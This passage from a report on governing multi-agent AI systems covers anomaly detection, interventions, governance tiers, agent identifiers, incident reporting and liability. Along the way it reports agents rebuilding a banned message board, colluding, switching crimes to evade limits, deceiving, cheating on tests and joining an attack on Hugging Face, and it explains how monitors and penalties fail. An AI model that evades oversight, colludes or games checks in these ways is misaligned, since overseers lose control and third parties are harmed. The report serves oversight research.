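The method detects changes with sequential tests, which update after each new observation. A common one is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". In its standard form, it keeps a running score:

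S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

x_t is the latest measurement, k is a level slightly above normal, and the alarm sounds when S passes a limit h. Suppose the firm's agents normally skip 2 per cent of identity checks, and Leila sets k at 4 and h at 10. One bad day at 9 per cent raises the score to 5, and it returns to zero within three normal days. If the rate rises to 7 per cent and stays there, the score goes 3, 6, 9, 12, and the alarm sounds on the fourth day. A higher h would give fewer false alarms but take longer to catch a real change.

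### How well adaptive accountability works

Alqithami tested the first version on simulated agents that shared a limited resource and were penalised for hoarding it. According to the abstract, which mentions up to 100 agents, interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90 per cent of configurations. But the results table covers 16 configurations with 10 or 50 agents, and gives only average reward and inequality. All 16 included the monitoring, so the table cannot show how much it helped.

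The table also shows that results at one group size may not hold at another. Redistributing part of the resource reduced inequality in all four comparisons with 50 agents but increased it in three of the four with ten.

The extended version has a proper comparison and 87,480 runs. The method reduced the share of interactions that broke a norm in 96 per cent of 324 settings, with almost no loss of overall benefit, but the typical reduction was only 11.9 per cent. If 20 per cent of interactions had broken a norm before, about 17.6 per cent still would. The paper also proves that if interventions cost more than an attacker stands to gain, the long-run share of compromised interactions will stay below 100 per cent. This guarantee is weak because a share of 99 per cent would satisfy it.

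Finding the culprit worked better. When one agent in ten was hostile, the top suspect was in fact hostile 97 per cent of the time. The median delay before detection was 71 steps. If each of the accounting firm's agents handled one invoice per step, they would process 2,840 invoices in that time, nearly a day and a half of work.

These agents learned by trial and error from numerical rewards, so the system could correct them by changing the rewards. Deployed language-model agents usually have no such reward to adjust. A governor would have to change their prompts, permissions or links instead, which may not produce the same results.

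### From slowing down to stopping

An alarm shouldn't always stop the work. Alqithami separates local measures, such as limiting one agent's messages, from changes to the whole system, and would have people decide whether to continue when the stakes are high. For Leila, the steps might look like this:

| What she sees | What she does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Variety falls, but nobody is harmed | Has her deputy, Omar, read a daily sample of cases | Some of Omar's time |
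| The alarm for skipped checks sounds | Halves the rate at which agents take invoices | Some late payments |
| Agents avoid a colleague that does the checks | Cuts off the shared notes and tests whether the avoidance stops | Repeated work |
| Money has gone to a false supplier | Pauses all payments and saves the logs | A backlog and unhappy suppliers |

Slowing the agents is useful when the evidence is unclear, because it gives people more time for each decision and limits the damage in the meantime. If a payment may be impossible to recover, Leila should pause the agents without slowing them first. She should also decide beforehand who can restart them and what that person needs to see first.

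### How an intervention can fail

Removing a channel may achieve little if the agents still have a reason to use it. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. Similarly, when the software in CoordX World limited how much of each crime was allowed, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching.

Penalties can fail for the same reason. In the third CoordX study, Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties, and the median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's profile still included an instruction to create conflict. By the researchers' rough calculation, agents could also still expect to gain influence from crime. An act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points and a proven report lost it 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report had led to a penalty, the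 expected loss would have been about 69 points, less than the gain.

Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible deceptions in their towns. Of its 81 flags, they confirmed 39 against the records and set aside 11 more because they were part of declared experiments. Some of the false alarms concerned agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. An automatic penalty would have punished those agents for honesty and, if penalties had any effect, discouraged others from reporting.

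False alarms also become more common as a governor tracks more measures. If Leila tracks 50 independent measures and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day, she will get at least one on about 40 per cent of days. She could reduce false alarms by raising every threshold, but she would miss more real problems.

To find a reasonable balance, Leila could follow AISI's approach to a monitor that looks for models cheating on tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as minimums because the monitor could still miss some cases. She could test her own monitor against skipped checks that Omar himself has found, and repeat this whenever the firm changes the model.

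## Governing agents that belong to different organisations

Leila can test her forty agents together, read their logs and stop them all because one firm owns them, but she can't do any of this with a supplier's agent. When agents have different owners, each owner governs only its own agents, and any wider governance has to come from agreements or public institutions, where these exist.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for the Australian government. The report divides deployments into three governance tiers according to the minimum common authority that binds any two interacting agents.

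| Tier | Who sets the rules | Why one agent's owner might trust another agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular** | One organisation, which deploys every agent | It knows where each agent came from |
| **Federated** | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform that sets terms | The shared rules bind the other owner |
| **Open** | Nobody, though some owners adopt voluntary standards | It can verify the other agent's claims, or has no reason to |

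An organisation's tier depends on what it chooses to connect to, regardless of how capable its agents are. Its tier can change without it noticing. For example, an insurer that builds a claims service for people may believe it governs every agent involved, but a customer could have their own agent fill in the form. A separate interface for agents wouldn't solve this, because an undeclared agent can still use the one meant for people.

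### One insurer's own agents

Suppose a home insurer, Fenwick, uses one agent to read new claims and another to decide what to pay. A customer reports a flooded kitchen. The first agent writes, "Storm damage to kitchen, £2,400, policy valid." This is all true, but the note leaves out the date of the flood. The second agent assumes the flood happened in last week's storm and pays for damage that occurred before the policy began.

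Such misunderstandings are common. Reid and colleagues cite research in which miscoordination between agents accounted for about a third of multi-agent system failures. Their main remedy is a structured handoff, in which agents pass information in a form with fixed fields, such as the policy number, incident date and amount claimed. An empty date field would stop the claim until somebody supplied the date.

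Fenwick can apply this remedy on its own. It can also compare each final decision with the customer's original claim, and log what each agent inferred as well as what it received.

### A repair network with shared rules

Fenwick then joins a network of thirty builders, whose agents exchange forms with its own on a shared platform. Fenwick's agent ticks a field called "authorised" to let a builder inspect the damage, but the builder's agent takes it as permission to start work and orders a £6,000 kitchen. The form is complete, and neither firm's log shows an error. Fenwick can't cancel the order alone, because the builder has already committed money to it.

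Fixed fields don't prevent this failure, since the firms attach different meanings to the same word. The remaining controls belong to different parties:

- **Fenwick** can require a person to approve any commitment above a set amount.
- **The network's members** can agree on what "authorised" means, test their agents together and name someone to settle disputes.
- **The platform's operator** can make both agents confirm the terms, then hold each order for a day so that a person can cancel it.

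The firms also need to link their records. Reid and colleagues suggest shared agent identities and logs in which each firm signs its own entries. A signature shows that the firm stands by the entry but doesn't prove that the recorded event happened.

### Strangers on the open web

Some customers live outside the network's area, so Fenwick lets its agent look for builders online. The agent checks one builder in a public reputation system and finds 200 good reports, but the same person runs the builder's agent and the 200 agents that wrote them. The builder takes a deposit and disappears. Security researchers call the use of many false identities in this way a Sybil attack.

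Fenwick can still treat every stranger as potentially hostile, cap deposits and allow its agent to contact only listed services. These measures reduce Fenwick's losses but leave the reputation system as easy to manipulate as before. The system's operator would need to know which identities belong to the same person, and no widely trusted service provides that information for agents. The system would also have to correct for language models' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism. Reid and colleagues found no system in use that meets either requirement.

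The safest option is to give the agent a narrow job. An agent that only copies claim documents into a form can do little damage, even if a stranger's agent wrote the documents. An agent that hires builders needs more freedom, and its safety depends partly on infrastructure that Fenwick doesn't control.

### Five actions for the gaps between owners

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a workshop in Paris on these gaps. The foundation's *New Memo* (2026) lists five areas for action from the workshop. The last column applies each to Fenwick's search for a builder.

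| Action | Proposal | What it could mean for Fenwick |
|---|---|---|
| **Identify** | Standard agent IDs and registries of models | Fenwick learns that one person wrote all 200 reports |
| **Evaluate** | Tests in which agents meet other organisations' systems | Insurers' and builders' agents process invented claims together |
| **Monitor** | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | A platform pauses a builder whose deposits suddenly triple |
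| **Report** | Ways to report incidents before they spread | Fenwick warns other insurers the same day |
| **Incentivise** | Liability rules, insurance and procurement standards | Fenwick pays less for its own cover if it hires only verified builders |

Identification comes first in practice, because a warning about a builder is of little use if the builder can return under another name. Joint testing may be the hardest to arrange. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva pointed out that no framework required or even enabled AI laboratories to test their agents against one another's. They proposed neutral sandboxes where rivals could do this without handing their models to each other.

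The five actions, like OpenAI's plan of August 2026, have not been assigned to anyone. At a later seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, the foundation asked who was best placed to carry out each action, but nobody has yet answered that question.

### From an identifier to a responsible person

An agent identifier would work somewhat like a car's number plate. The process has five steps:

1. An issuer checks who owns the agent and gives it an identifier tied to that owner. Every running copy gets its own.
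2. When the agent contacts another, it presents a credential that the other can check cryptographically.
3. Both owners record the identifiers with each action.
4. If something goes wrong, an investigator traces the identifier to the owner through the issuer.
5. The issuer can cancel the credential of an agent that shouldn't be operating.

Technical standards exist for most of this, but there is no trusted issuer of credentials. Reid and colleagues compare the gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. A company that sells agents can identify its own agents but has no reason to identify one that somebody runs at home. Cancelling credentials is also difficult. Current decentralised systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

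Knowing who owns an agent may not be enough to determine who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would attach legal terms to each agent, check those terms whenever the agent acts, and record who holds the rights to what it produces. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. However, they designed the system they recommend, and they list its empirical validation among the open questions.

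Identifying agents could greatly reduce people's privacy. If a customer's agent uses one identifier everywhere, Fenwick might learn that the agent handling her kitchen claim has also been asking about divorce lawyers. Her agent could instead use a different identifier with each business, which only the issuer could link. It could also prove a single fact, such as that it acts for the policyholder, without revealing anything else. Both methods limit what businesses can learn about her, but the first gives the issuer a record of her dealings, so the law would have to restrict who can see it. Separate identifiers also make it harder for businesses to notice that 200 agents belong to one person, unless the issuer limits how many each person may have.

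Openness would also decline. To stop one person from posing as many, an issuer might ask for a passport, phone number or bank card, which would exclude people without them. Most services could refuse to deal with hobbyists who run open-source agents. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests maritime law as a model for international cooperation, but shipowners can register in countries with lax rules, and agents' owners could likewise look for the least careful issuer.

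A sensible compromise is to require identifiers only for riskier actions. An agent could read public pages without an identifier but would need one to file a claim or take a deposit.

### Whether restraint survives competition

Identifiers help only if somebody acts on what they reveal. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) give the example of a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while ten carry on and return with a catch, so more captains may ignore the next warning. Bariach and Law argue that well-behaved agents will face the same disadvantage wherever nobody enforces restraint.

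A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose one boat in ten ignores warnings at first, those boats earn 20 per cent more each season than boats that heed them, and captains copy one another in proportion to earnings. The ratio of boats that ignore warnings to boats that heed them then grows by a fifth each season, and after thirteen seasons most boats ignore warnings. An expected fine larger than the extra earnings would reverse the trend.

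*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists such selection pressures among seven factors that make groups of agents riskier. Reid and colleagues apply the same reasoning to shared resources, where firms whose agents limit their use soon lose out to firms whose agents don't. They therefore want the shared rules to limit everyone.

The comparison with fishing is imperfect because agents don't choose their own training. A few developers supply most of the leading models, so if all of them trained their models to show restraint, an owner who wanted an unrestrained agent would have to look elsewhere. The owner could use a downloadable model, but it would often be less capable. Customers might also reward restraint, for example by choosing an insurer whose agent pays fair claims promptly.

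Customers can only do this if they notice the difference. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a week-long market in which Anthropic's agents traded for 69 employees. In some runs, people were randomly assigned a stronger or weaker model to represent them. Those with the weaker model got worse deals but rated them almost exactly as fair as the others rated theirs. A customer whose agent accepts a low settlement from Fenwick may likewise never know that a better agent would have got more.

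The main reply to Bariach and Law is that better individual agents still make the group safer. They accept this, and the evidence on single agents supports it where one bad act is enough to cause harm. If each of 100 agents independently has a one in 100 chance of leaking a password, the chance that at least one leaks it is 63 per cent. Training that cuts each agent's chance to one in 1,000 reduces the group's chance to about 10 per cent.

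A forum post, *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, takes the reply further, arguing that the agents that attacked Hugging Face each cared more about their goal than about the law or the damage, and that no group dynamic was needed. METR's findings on the recruits' motives partly support this, and agents with better values might have refused. But the agents also relied on shared logins and on one another's permission, so the group affected what they could do and what they thought they were allowed to do.

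Better values wouldn't prevent every failure, either. Reid and colleagues describe a market where one seller cuts its price slightly and many shopping agents switch to it at once. If that seller were Fenwick, it might raise its price to cope with the demand. The agents would then all switch to the next insurer, which would do the same. Every agent would be serving its owner well. A compulsory delay before switching would slow the cycle, but no insurer or customer could impose one on the whole market.

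The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends both training agents to cooperate and changing the environment they work in. Baronchelli argues that each customer may authorise an agent to make a deal, but nobody authorised the standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in financial markets.

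### What current rules cover

Governments have started to write rules for advanced AI, but few of these rules deal with interactions between different owners' agents.

| Rule or programme | What it covers | Main gap for Fenwick |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable interactions with other AI systems | Home insurance claims are not on the high-risk list |
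| **Singapore's framework for agentic AI (2026)** | Advice on agent identities, tracing data between agents and mapping where it goes | It is voluntary |
| **US agent standards work (2026)** | Security, identity and ways for agents to work together | It is voluntary, and early work on identity focused on agents inside organisations |
| **California's SB 53** | Large developers of the most advanced models must publish safety frameworks, and developers must report critical incidents | It has no specific rules on interaction and doesn't cover insurers |
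| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027** | Similar duties, with faster reporting | It has the same gaps |

The EU law comes closest to governing interaction between AI systems. Providers must assess the risk of misuse that could foreseeably result from such interaction. Once a high-risk system is in use, its provider must also monitor its interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models also lists collusion and poor coordination with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk.

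These duties still apply to one provider at a time. Even if home insurance claims were on the high-risk list, the provider of Fenwick's agent couldn't inspect the builder's agent. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it creates no similar duty towards other agents. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in some cases until December 2027.

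Older laws fill some of the gaps. Fenwick must handle claims fairly whether a person or an agent does the work. Competition law restricts price-fixing, but it largely doesn't cover agents that keep prices high without an agreement.

### A deadline that may never start

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. Neither deadline applies until somebody recognises an incident that meets the legal definition.

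California's definition covers theft of a model or loss of control over it, if this kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could, in one of several listed ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's law, as amended in 2026, uses a similar definition.

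In a hypothetical incident after a storm, claims agents at twelve insurers ask customers for one more document whenever a claim looks doubtful. The customers' agents respond by sending the whole file again, which the insurers' software treats as a new claim and puts at the back of the queue. As a result, 40,000 households wait an extra six weeks for payment. If the delay costs each household £1,000, the total loss is £40 million.

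Neither state's law would require a report, because nobody has died, no model has deceived its developer, and the loss is far below the threshold. Even a larger loss might go unreported, because the duty to report falls on model developers, who can't see the insurers' queues. Each insurer sees only a few thousand slow claims of its own, so nobody may discover the incident, in which case a 72-hour deadline is no better than a 15-day one.

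The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property, even when an AI system causes it indirectly. But for high-risk systems, the duty to report depends on the provider finding a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. Such a link is difficult to find when the harm comes from two systems that each work as intended.

OpenAI's case shows that a shorter reporting deadline can matter once somebody recognises a problem. Its staff identified an agent message board on 27 June 2026, and the most intense phase of the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If the discovery had triggered the reporting requirements, New York's deadline would have been 30 June, in time for a warning, and California's would have been 12 July, a day after that phase began. But the board had caused no injuries by June, so it probably wouldn't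 have met either state's definition of a reportable incident.

A better rule would also cover suspicious patterns, as OpenAI's new internal trigger for unauthorised coordination does. For the storm claims, a regulator could collect a weekly count of claims open for more than thirty days. A sudden rise at all twelve insurers would justify an investigation, and the regulator could spot it without reading any agent's log. Many such alarms would be harmless, so the reports should be short and confidential. Confidentiality would also encourage firms to report failures they now keep to themselves. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases mostly record dramatic failures.

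### Liability when no single act caused the harm

Even a complete record may not show who should pay for a harm, because the harm may have no decisive cause. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from harm that investigators can't trace because the records are poor, where better logs help.

Suppose a leak damages the home of Nadia, one of Fenwick's customers. Five agents, working for Fenwick and for a loss adjuster, a surveyor, a builder and a supplier, must respond in turn before repairs can start. Each takes two days, although its contract allows three, so the repairs start ten days late. Damp ruins the ceiling if the delay is longer than six days, and Nadia's new ceiling costs £10,000.

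Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If any one agent had replied at once, the delay would still have been eight days and the ceiling would still have been ruined, so none of the five firms would be liable under this test.

Courts have sometimes relaxed this test. In 2002, Britain's highest court allowed workers with an asbestos-related cancer to claim from any employer that had materially increased their risk. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed drug makers to be held liable in proportion to their market share when a victim couldn't tell which of them had made a harmful drug. But those cases involved negligent employers and an allegedly defective drug, whereas the five firms kept to their contracts. Nadia would have to find some other fault, such as Fenwick's failure to limit the total delay.

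She might succeed. As Blycha and colleagues explain, the legal test is generally whether a kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. Fenwick therefore couldn't defend itself just by showing that its agent was unpredictable. It couldn't blame the agent either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

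Blycha and colleagues leave open whether owners should face strict liability, meaning liability even without fault. They warn that it could discourage firms from using agents at all unless the firms can manage and insure the risk. The rule for dividing the loss matters more to Nadia than strict liability, which might not help her even if it applied, because a claimant usually still has to prove causation.

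| Rule | What Nadia receives if one firm is bankrupt | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays only for harm it caused alone | Nothing | Nadia |
| Each firm pays an equal share | £8,000 | Nadia, for the missing share |
| Nadia can claim the full amount from any solvent firm | £10,000 | Whichever firm she chooses |
| The network's agreement makes Fenwick pay first | £10,000, if Fenwick is solvent | Fenwick, until it recovers money from the others |

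The last rule suits a federated network best because Nadia already deals with Fenwick, Fenwick is well placed to limit the total delay, and the firms can agree on the rule before anything goes wrong.

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how other connected products could foreseeably affect it. Companies liable for the same damage can each owe the full amount. The directive could help someone with a ruined ceiling if one of the agents was defective, but not the storm victims whose only loss was late payment, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

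American courts have begun to consider developers' responsibilities. In *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. The case may clarify what precautions a developer must take to protect the public, but it may offer less guidance on harm spread across several companies, because it concerns one developer's own agents.

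In an open environment, Nadia may have no agreement to rely on and no way to find an agent's owner. A fund could compensate people harmed by untraceable agents, much as Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on insurers to compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. The money would come from owners who can be found. They would be paying for harm done by other people's agents, so the fund would be fairer and cheaper if identifiers had already made untraceable agents rare.
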